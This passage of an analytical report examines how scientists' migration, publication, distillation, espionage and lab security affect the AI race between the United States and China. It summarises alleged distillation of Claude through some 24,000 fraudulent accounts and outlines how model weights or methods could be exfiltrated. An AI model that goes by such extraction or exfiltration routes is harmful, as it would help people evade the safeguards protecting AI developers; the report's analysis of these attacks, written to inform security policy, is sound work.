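The study measured the effect using the US patent office's classes, which group inventions by technology. German and Austrian chemists had patents in 166 classes, and the émigrés to America had patents in 60 of those. After 1933, patenting by American inventors grew 31% more in the émigrés' classes than in the other 106.

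The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to take off, so Moser, Voena and Waldinger also made an estimate based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody could have chosen a field for its prospects in America. This gave a larger effect, 71%, possibly because prejudice kept the émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The estimates fall noticeably, though, when the analysis allows for trends that had begun in each class before 1933, so neither percentage is exact.

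Very little of the growth came from the émigrés' own inventions. Only 13 of the 26 received an American patent, and together they had 157 over fifty years. Most of the growth came from Americans who entered the émigrés' fields, most of whom had not patented in any of the 166 classes before. Established American inventors did not become more productive.

Patents also don't reflect the émigrés' work on the atomic bomb, most of which was secret. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe all helped to develop the bomb, which was probably the émigrés' most important contribution to American power.

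### Scientists the quotas kept away

The United States had already begun to turn away foreign scientists too, mostly by accident. Laws of 1921 and 1924 set immigration quotas by nationality to keep out poor and unskilled people from Eastern and Southern Europe. The second law cut immigration from Italy by more than 90%, but from Britain and Ireland by only 19%. Professors and students were exempt.

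Many foreign students and professors stayed away from the United States even though its immigration quotas didn't cover them. Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, used biographies of 82,094 American scientists to find out when the foreign-born ones had arrived. Until 1924, about as many came from Eastern and Southern Europe as from Northern and Western Europe. After that, arrivals from Eastern and Southern Europe fell sharply, while those from Northern and Western Europe kept growing. The study uses this difference to estimate that the United States lost 1,164 scientists over about thirty years. An earlier version, Moser and San (2019), *Immigration, Science and Invention*, estimated 1,170. About two-thirds of the missing scientists would have come as students or professors. Of the Eastern and Southern European scientists already in the country, 95% stayed.

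The study identified research fields in which scientists in Eastern and Southern Europe had been especially active before the quotas. After 1924, American scientists patented 30% less in these fields relative to others, and the gap lasted into the 1950s. Canada had no such quotas, and its scientists did not patent less in the same fields, so it is unlikely that the fields were running out of ideas.

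Here too, most of the effect came through other people. The missing scientists' own inventions account for only about 6% of the 21,674 missing patents. The country lost about 38 patents for each missing physical scientist, who would have produced only two or three of them personally. That ratio looks too large to take literally, since other things may have held back these fields in America. But one scientist's absence could affect many colleagues. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős couldn't return to the United States between 1954 and 1963 because the government refused him a visa. Americans made up 60% of his new co-authors before then and 24% while he was away.

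The two studies differ on how migration affects people already established in a field. The quotas seem to have made established American scientists less productive, but the arrival of the German chemists did not make established inventors more productive. In both cases, though, the country gained or lost much more than the migrants' own work.

### When newcomers displace others

Soviet mathematicians are the main counterexample. More than 1,000 of them emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about 30% settled in the United States, according to a 2012 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Some Soviet specialities overlapped heavily with American research and others hardly at all, so researchers can compare American mathematicians who suddenly had new competitors with those who didn't.

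Borjas and Doran found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work published less after 1992. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write a "home run" paper. Papers by the Soviet arrivals made up for the lost American output, but there is no sign that they greatly increased the total.

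Mathematics had a limited number of department jobs and journal pages, but in chemistry a new invention could bring in money to hire more chemists. So newcomers add most in fields where jobs and other resources can grow with them, and partly replace the people already there when those resources are fixed.

Even the mathematicians' case gives a government little reason to expel anyone. Individual Americans lost out, but the country as a whole produced about as much mathematics as before. The case does suggest that when a scientist leaves, a country may lose less than that scientist's own output if someone equally good is waiting for the job.

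### The China Initiative

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme meant to stop Chinese economic espionage. The department never published a full list of cases. MIT Technology Review compiled one in December 2021 and found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. That rate makes the programme look worse than it was, because many of the accused hackers were in China and out of reach, and several cases were still open. Some cases involved real espionage and ended in long prison sentences.

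The cases against university scientists went badly for prosecutors. About half of the new cases in 2020 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant failing to mention Chinese jobs or grants on official forms. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury couldn't agree on a verdict. Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, fought his case for nearly five years before an appeals court threw out his last conviction in 2024.

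The best-known scientist convicted was Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied about his payments from a Chinese recruitment programme. In 2025 he took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. He had broken the law and the United States didn't deport him, but China still gained one of the world's leading nanoscientists.

The Justice Department closed the China Initiative after a review. Its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception of bias. A parallel inquiry by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, probably affected more scientists. The journal *Science* reported in 2023 that more than 100 scientists had lost their jobs in that inquiry, most without being criminally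 charged.

The fear spread well beyond the people under investigation. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and his colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more willing to answer, and thinking about leaving is very different from leaving. But the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States did increase by 75% after the programme began, and about two-thirds of them went to China.

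The China Initiative cannot explain the whole increase. The pandemic, attacks on Asian Americans and better jobs in China came in the same years. The drop in Chinese doctoral enrolment that Flynn, Glennon and their colleagues measured had also begun before the programme existed.

There is better evidence of the effect on scientists who stayed. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and their co-authors compared American life scientists who had collaborators in China with similar scientists who had collaborators in other countries. After the health institutes' investigations began, the group with collaborators in China became less productive, especially when papers were weighted by citations. Because both groups had foreign collaborators, the comparison removes much of the pandemic's effect, though perhaps not all, since travel to China stopped for longer than travel to most other places.

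None of the scientists named above worked mainly on AI, and medical research differs from AI in many ways. But an AI professor with a former student in Beijing had the same reasons to worry.

### Detentions and refusals since 2025

The clearest documented cases of the United States driving out AI researchers date from 2025 and are mostly refusals and cancelled records. Stories about such cases spread quickly, and people can easily mistake a visa problem for a deportation.

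The case closest to a frontier lab is that of Kai Chen, a Canadian who had lived in the United States for 12 years and worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In April 2025 the government refused Chen a green card, and Chen left for Vancouver, planning to keep working for OpenAI from there. Colleagues confirmed the refusal publicly, and many people took it as an example of the administration's hostility to immigrants. But OpenAI said the cause might have been a mistake in the paperwork, which Chen had filed before joining the company, and a political motive has not been established. The case shows that a lab can sometimes keep a researcher whom the country turns away.

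That spring the immigration authorities also cancelled thousands of the records that allow foreign students to stay, often because of a minor encounter with the police. Suguru Onda, a Japanese doctoral student in computer science at Brigham Young University, had little on his record except speeding tickets and a dismissed citation over a fishing trip. Xiaotian Liu, a Chinese doctoral student in computer science at Dartmouth College, had no criminal record and won a court order protecting his status. The government restored most of the records in late April after losing a series of such lawsuits.

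Xiaofeng Wang, a well-known computer security professor at Indiana University, lost his job in March 2025, the same day FBI agents searched his homes. The university removed his web page, and people online speculated that he had disappeared or had been a spy. Within days, his lawyer said that he was safe and that the government had not arrested or charged him.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". A few months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. Neither statement shows what happened to any particular AI student, but the organisers of the NeurIPS conference added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because so many people had trouble getting American visas.

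None of these cases resembles Qian's, and they are too few to affect the national totals by themselves. If the quotas of the 1920s are any guide, the more important effect is on people who hear such stories and don't apply.

### What carries over to AI

The equipment comparison probably doesn't apply to AI, which depends far more on expensive hardware than 1930s science did. In the German universities, losing 10% of the people did four times as much damage as losing 10% of the buildings. AI labs' budgets suggest that losing compute would do more damage than losing researchers. In the earlier production function, with σ at 1 and compute weighted at two-thirds, losing 10% of its compute lowers a country's research effort by 6.8%, while losing 10% of its researchers lowers it by 3.5%.

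The finding about recovery may apply better to AI, at least for the United States. AI chips are mass-produced, so an American lab that lost some in a fire could buy more. In that respect, they are more like a bombed lecture hall than an instrument that took one scientist ten years to build. Export controls would make the same loss much harder for a Chinese lab to repair. Researchers are harder to replace in either country, and the German departments suffered for decades because their later hires were worse. American AI research would be vulnerable to the same problem because it depends heavily on people from abroad.

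The 3.5% figure also leaves out researchers' influence on others, which accounted for most of the effect in the studies of émigrés and quotas. If AI researchers draw people into their fields as the German chemists did, losing them does much more harm than the formula implies.

But a shortage of compute could limit AI researchers as the shortage of journal pages and professorships limited mathematicians. If a lab's chips are already fully booked, a new researcher can use them only by taking time from someone else. When a researcher leaves, others can use the freed time, so the lab loses less. This applies more to China, where chips are scarcer, so each departure probably hurts the United States more.

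Knowledge also goes out of date much faster in AI than it did in rocketry. Qian was still the best-qualified missile expert in China after five years away from secret work. An AI researcher shut out of the labs from late 2021 to late 2026 would have missed ChatGPT, reasoning models and almost everything labs now do. Because the lag between the two countries is only months, details of a training method may lose most of their value within a year. Experience of running large experiments and judging which ideas are worth testing probably stays useful for longer.

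China needs returning scientists less than it did in 1955. When Qian returned, about a hundred people in China had similar training. Thousands of published AI researchers work there today, so one more good researcher makes little difference, though an exceptional one might still found a company like Moonshot.

Historically, the effects were also slow to appear. The German émigré chemists took out fewer than five American patents a year until 1940, and their collaborators were most active in the decades after that. Losing established scientists does damage sooner than losing students, and the China Initiative's university cases frightened established scientists most.

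## How knowledge passes from one country's labs to another's

Researchers who change countries take know-how with them, but labs also learn from each other without anyone moving. They read papers, download models, rebuild what a rival has shown to be possible, train on a rival's outputs and sometimes steal. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Channel | What passes | Usual delay | What the follower still needs |
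|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Methods | Months to two years | Compute and data |
| Open weights | A finished model | Hours or days | Chips to run it |
| Job moves | Unwritten know-how | Months to two years | Compute and a team |
| Rebuilding | Knowledge that something works | Two to seven months | Experiments to find the details |
| Distillation | Some of a model's skills | Weeks or months | A decent model to train |
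| Theft | Anything a lab keeps private | Days for weights, longer for designs | Chips, and people who understand the material |

### Papers and open weights

Labs around the world can read a published method the day it appears, but putting it to work takes longer. OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. Huawei announced a Chinese model of similar size, PanGu-α, 11 months later, though it had trained on much less text. Meta took two years to release OPT-175B, which it explicitly built to match GPT-3. Both companies still had to find the data and chips and get a huge training run to work.

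Papers also help the leading country, since American labs can use the methods that DeepSeek publishes. American labs now publish little about how they build their own best models, so papers may spread more knowledge about frontier models from China to America than the reverse.

A lab that downloads open weights gets a finished model immediately, but it must do further research to surpass that model. In 2023, Chinese start-ups gained a lot from American releases. 01.AI, for example, acknowledged that its first model used the same basic design as Meta's Llama. Today the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a Chinese lab has less to gain from downloading an American one.

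### People changing jobs

Papers rarely describe failed experiments. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows about many of them, as well as which small tests to trust and what tends to go wrong in a large run. Employers can't easily stop people from using such knowledge elsewhere. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade-secret law protects confidential documents and specific secret methods, but not an engineer's general skill.

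Elon Musk's xAI shows how quickly experienced people can catch up. He announced the company in July 2023 with a founding team drawn largely from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Its Grok 3 model was close to the frontier 19 months later. But xAI had also built one of the world's largest chip clusters, which a Chinese start-up with equally good staff couldn't have done under the export controls.

In a similar case in chipmaking, the engineer did move between countries. Liang Mong-song, a senior engineer at Taiwan's TSMC, left for South Korea and later worked for Samsung. Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015 to protect TSMC's secrets. In 2017 he joined the Chinese manufacturer SMIC as joint chief executive, and two years later SMIC was making 14-nanometre chips, about four years after TSMC had started making comparable ones. Liang wrote in 2020 that his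 team had done in three years what would take others ten or more. He had an interest in saying so, and thousands of other engineers contributed to the work. Still, SMIC progressed much faster under him than before, until the ban on the most advanced chipmaking machines held it back.

A returnee like Moonshot's Yang Zhilin can matter a great deal to China, but most of the AI know-how that people have carried between countries has gone to American labs.

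### Rebuilding a known result

When a lab announces a breakthrough, rivals learn that the goal is reachable, even if the lab keeps its method secret. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ideas, exactly one of which works, and tries them in random order. It will need 5.5 attempts on average. If a rival's announcement narrows the list to two, the average drops to 1.5, about a quarter as many.

The best-documented case is AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. When it won an international contest in late 2020, outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much training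 compute. By the time DeepMind published its full method, on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, secrecy was protecting a lead of only about ten points.

Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model within ten weeks, Alibaba followed about a week later, and Google released one in December. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer than these intervals.

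Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a lab that understood a new model perfectly on launch day would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leader kept improving. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose by 2–3% when other companies in related technologies spent 10% more on research. If that relationship held for a tenfold increase in their spending, the company's value would rise by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. This is at most weak evidence, because market value is a poor stand-in for AI capability.

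Chinese developers are probably doing a good deal of the research in parallel with American labs. Training takes three months, so a lab that waited for each American release before starting to copy it would struggle to stay only four months behind.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a 95% chance and "Sydney" 4%, the student learns both the answer and which mistake is most plausible. A rival company usually sees only the finished text, so it uses the teacher's answers as training examples. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

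DeepSeek did this openly with R1. It used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train several smaller models from other families. The model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics test, not far below R1's 79.8%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, they scored 62.1% and 33.8%, against R1's 71.5%.

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. For those student models, Epoch AI found that it cut compute severalfold when measured by GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude when measured by a set of mathematics problems. Epoch is wary of such narrow measures and looks for models that kept a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one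 of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI based its guess of a several-fold saving on this patchy evidence and doubts a tenfold saving for several reasons. Small student models lose skills, as the R1 figures show, and distilled models can do well on familiar benchmarks but worse on questions that require wide knowledge. Imitation alone also doesn't seem to be enough for strong reasoning across many settings. For that, a model usually has to practise on problems and learn from its own successes and failures, which takes compute and a large supply of suitable tasks. Leading labs can also keep their best models from the public, leaving rivals to distil weaker ones.

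Even a threefold saving would roughly halve the lead of ten months or so that a tenfold gap in compute implies.

### The accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models on an "industrial" scale. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and its limits on where people may use the model. Anthropic described distillation itself as a legitimate method.

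*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks down Anthropic's figures. The table's last column uses Nathan Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, as does Epoch AI.

| Lab | Alleged exchanges | Main subjects | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | AI agents, tool use, coding | 34 billion |
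| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents | 130 billion |

DeepSeek is the most famous of the three, but it accounts for less than 1% of the alleged exchanges. Its 1.5 billion tokens would be less than half of what it used to distil R1 into smaller models, so this episode can explain very little of DeepSeek's success. But Lambert thinks the amount of data in MiniMax's share could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, and Epoch AI agrees.

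The counts don't show what the labs did with Claude's answers. Engineers could have used some of the exchanges to get help with their own programming, which might also break Anthropic's rules but would transfer much less knowledge.

None of the three companies seems to have replied publicly in detail. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation that it built R1 by copying OpenAI's models. In material published alongside its paper in *Nature* in September 2025, its researchers denied having trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained text written by other companies' models. Almost any lab that trains on the recent internet has such text in its training data.

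Outsiders have tried to trace which models learned from which by comparing the words and phrases that each overuses. One such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from learning from OpenAI's models to learning from Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this analysis. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

Fortune (2026) raises the question of where standard industry practice begins, and the law is unclear on this. Anthropic's published complaint concerns broken terms of service. A company would have difficulty claiming copyright in a model's answers because American law generally protects only human authorship.

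The White House has accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. That intelligence could help the companies recognise who is behind an account. But a lab that sells access to millions of customers will probably never be able to prevent all copying of its model's skills.

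### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The best-documented case of AI theft is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024, and prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential material, most of it between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but they did not include model weights.

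While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty on all 14 counts, as Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports.

On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's convictions for economic espionage but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, and Chhabria ruled that the evidence fell short. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China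 reach the international level in computing infrastructure, but he applied in late 2023, months after most of the copying. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret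 AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to him, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Very little of this seems to have reached a working Chinese supercomputer. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone. His company had two full-time employees and one part-timer. An expert witness thought it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents in dispute. The defence paid for that opinion, but it is consistent with what a Chinese recruiter told Ding: one company doubted him because Google's systems were so specialised that Google engineers might not adapt well elsewhere.

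When the head of the first start-up asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Lawyers argue over this distinction in many such cases. If Ding had resigned, taken no files and built a similar system from memory, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case, and China might have gained about as much.

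### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI was investigating a recording device found at OpenAI's office. The US Department of Justice announced a charge against an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors accuse him of hiding the device in an executive conference room. Meetings there covered research, product plans, dealings with governments and commercial relationships, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). OpenAI's staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after they think it was installed.

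The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting speech, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). He is not charged with stealing trade secrets or spying for a government, but prosecutors allege that he had foreign support. They say a Saudi military official booked and paid for the engineer's wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). His lawyers say that the official is a relative by marriage and that the family had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia.

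A judge at first refused to release the engineer, but a ruling in late November allowed it on a $1 million bond (AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors now want him back in custody. Nobody has shown publicly that any recording left the building. Even if one did, two days of executives' conversation might reveal a lab's direction but would not give anyone a trained model.

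### Stolen model weights

Weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief with enough chips could run the model straight away, but the advantage would fade. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about five months after Fable 5's release. A Chinese lab that had stolen Fable 5's weights on launch day would have reached that level about five months before Moonshot. By November it would have had a model no better than Moonshot's, unless it had used the stolen model to speed up its research or had distilled it without any limit on access.

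No public case involves the theft of a frontier model's weights. In the OpenAI case, the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

Several weaker models have leaked. In October 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, a small American company, and its image-generating model turned up online. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week copies were circulating freely. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. None of these leaks gave one country's labs a visible advantage over another's. Llama probably spread the most widely of the three, but Meta openly released its successor in July 2023.

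### Whether theft has changed a national lead

No documented theft has clearly changed which country leads in AI, or by how much, but theft did narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed American bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. The Soviet Union still had to find enough uranium and build reactors, much as a lab with stolen methods would still need chips.

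Public cases probably undercount AI thefts, because copying leaves the original in place and a victim may never notice. Google questioned Ding about some of his files in early December 2023 and closed the inquiry after he signed a statement. About three weeks later, an outsider told the company about Ding's presentation to investors in Beijing. Testimony described in The Wire China suggests that without the tip he might have moved to China unnoticed, though The Next Web credits Google with detecting the theft.

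Companies that do discover a theft may keep quiet. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI's executives told their staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A trial could also reveal the secrets it is meant to protect, and intelligence agencies have reasons not to announce what they know.

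Some labs and officials also have reasons to overstate theft. A lab that blames theft for a rival's progress doesn't have to admit that the rival is good, and alarming cases help officials who want tighter controls. The failed prosecutions of the China Initiative are a reason to wait for evidence before counting an accusation as a theft.

Chinese labs trailed American labs by at least four months on Epoch AI's capability index from 2023 to the end of 2025. If they had been stealing each new American model and releasing it on launch day, they would have stayed level, so the lag puts some limit on what undetected theft could have achieved. Theft may still have shortened the lag, and a government could be using stolen weights in secret, which no public benchmark would reveal.

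Matt Sheehan, who tracked the careers of Chinese researchers in America, told KrASIA that nobody can know what share of them is involved in espionage. But he estimates that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and he finds it very hard to imagine that thefts could match that contribution. His comparison concerns the average effect on American research, so a single theft of frontier weights at the wrong moment could still do more harm than it suggests.

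## What secrecy gains and what it costs

In *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for secrecy because better methods save so much compute. He estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year, so a country that kept several years of such methods to itself would have the equivalent of 10 to 100 times its rival's compute. He thinks export controls only about triple what Chinese labs pay for compute, and concludes that careless labs give away more than the controls protect.

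In 2024 he was less worried about stolen weights than about leaked methods, because a thief who took GPT-4 would soon have an outdated model. Methods for the next generation of models were already circulating among thousands of employees, and he predicted that the most important ones would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

### How long a secret lasts

The value of a secret method depends on how soon rivals find it. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a lab whose methods are always *d* years ahead has an advantage equivalent to 10^(*d*/2) times the compute. If its secrets last two years, that is a factor of 10, and if they last four years, a factor of 100. If rivals catch up in seven months, the advantage is only about twofold. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 with its own reasoning model in ten weeks, and a lead of that length is equivalent to about 1.25 times the compute.

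Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but only months ahead if the secrets leaked. Chinese labs are only months behind, which could be because of leaks, or because Chinese researchers are good at inventing things or at working out what a rival must have done. Several labs followed o1 quickly, which suggests that rediscovery explains much of why the gap is small. His factor of 10 to 100 therefore looks more like an upper limit than a likely gain from secrecy.

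He also argues that strict security is worth slower research. A 10% slowdown may be bad for one lab competing with its neighbours, but in his view the country does better with 90% of its speed as an advantage than with none. This assumes that without strict security everything leaks at once. If a rival does its own research at full speed, the leader loses 1.2 months of progress every year to a 10% slowdown. A security drive that set the rival back by three months would then lose its benefit after two and a half years. If the rival can only copy, it slows down along with the leader, and the leader loses no ground. China's labs are probably somewhere in between.

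Aschenbrenner's best example of successful secrecy is the quantitative trading firm. People in the business told him that an hour's conversation could give away enough to wipe out a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. But AI labs, unlike trading firms, have to show customers what their new models can do, so rivals learn what to look for. Secrecy probably protects a small training trick, which leaves no trace in the finished product, much better than it protects a big idea such as reasoning models.

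### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for judging a lab's security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels for protecting weights, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended the scale to methods and know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). The right-hand column gives examples of measures they think a lab would need to protect its methods.

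| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins, software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal compartments, staff screening, no personal devices |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Computers cut off from the internet, strict travel policies |
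| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

RAND's model of a level-five attack is about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Weights are easier to guard than methods because they are large and can stay on a few servers. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes up one byte, the whole file is 2.8 terabytes. If a lab limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, a thief would need about a month to copy it. A method may fit into a few sentences, and researchers need to discuss it to improve it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways methods could leak, including conference talks and conversations at parties.

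Their main remedy is to divide research into compartments, so that few people know everything. At level five, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is awkward for AI research, because someone who understands both the training data and the chips may notice a problem that a specialist in only one would miss. Level four already rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. The 20 experts they consulted mostly agreed about the basic measures and about how much the strict ones would cost. They disagreed about whether the extra protection was worth the money and lost productivity.

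Labs don't publish enough for outsiders to determine their exact security levels. Aschenbrenner reports that Google DeepMind put itself at level zero of its own scale in 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already be taking the measures in the first two levels. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that AI companies are far from being able to resist attacks by states, and that getting there would slow research a lot.

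A reasonable guess is that the leading American labs are around security level two or three. In the talk *Security*, a co-leader of a task force of about 40 people says it aims to give American labs the option of level five within three years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write down the requirements. Special buildings and staff clearances can take years, so a lab that waits until it has something worth spending a billion dollars to steal will probably be too late.

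### The atomic bomb

A commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence in 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on more than 100 interviews to examine how the government could set up and secure such a project. The original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each of them to know only what their own job required.

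The Manhattan Project told most workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs, but it made an exception for its hardest science. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, to let the laboratory's scientists discuss one another's problems, because they could not design a bomb in isolation. Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, took part in those discussions. Restricting them would have given him less to pass on, but it might also have delayed the bomb.

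The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and a month after the first American test. The bomb copied the design the United States had used at Nagasaki. If espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, as Holloway estimates, it cut the American lead by a fifth to a third. Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951, which supports his estimate. American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test, but that may only be because they knew so little about the Soviet programme.

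Some of the most useful information was public. After the bombing of Hiroshima, every government knew that atomic bombs worked. A few days later the American government published an official history, the Smyth Report, which described the main ways of producing the material for a bomb. Soviet scientists also had to check what the spies sent, since it could have contained mistakes or deliberate falsehoods.

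Aschenbrenner's own example is graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements at Columbia University showed that graphite would work, and the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him to keep the result secret. In Germany, the physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite wouldn't work, and German scientists turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner writes that this doomed the German effort to build a bomb.

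Fermi's silence about his graphite result probably did some damage to the German nuclear programme, and it hardly hindered the American one because his colleagues could still use the result. But Germany's own decisions also held its programme back. Other German scientists realised that impurities might have spoiled Bothe's graphite, but the army thought purer graphite would cost too much. In 1942 the German authorities also decided against an industrial-scale effort.

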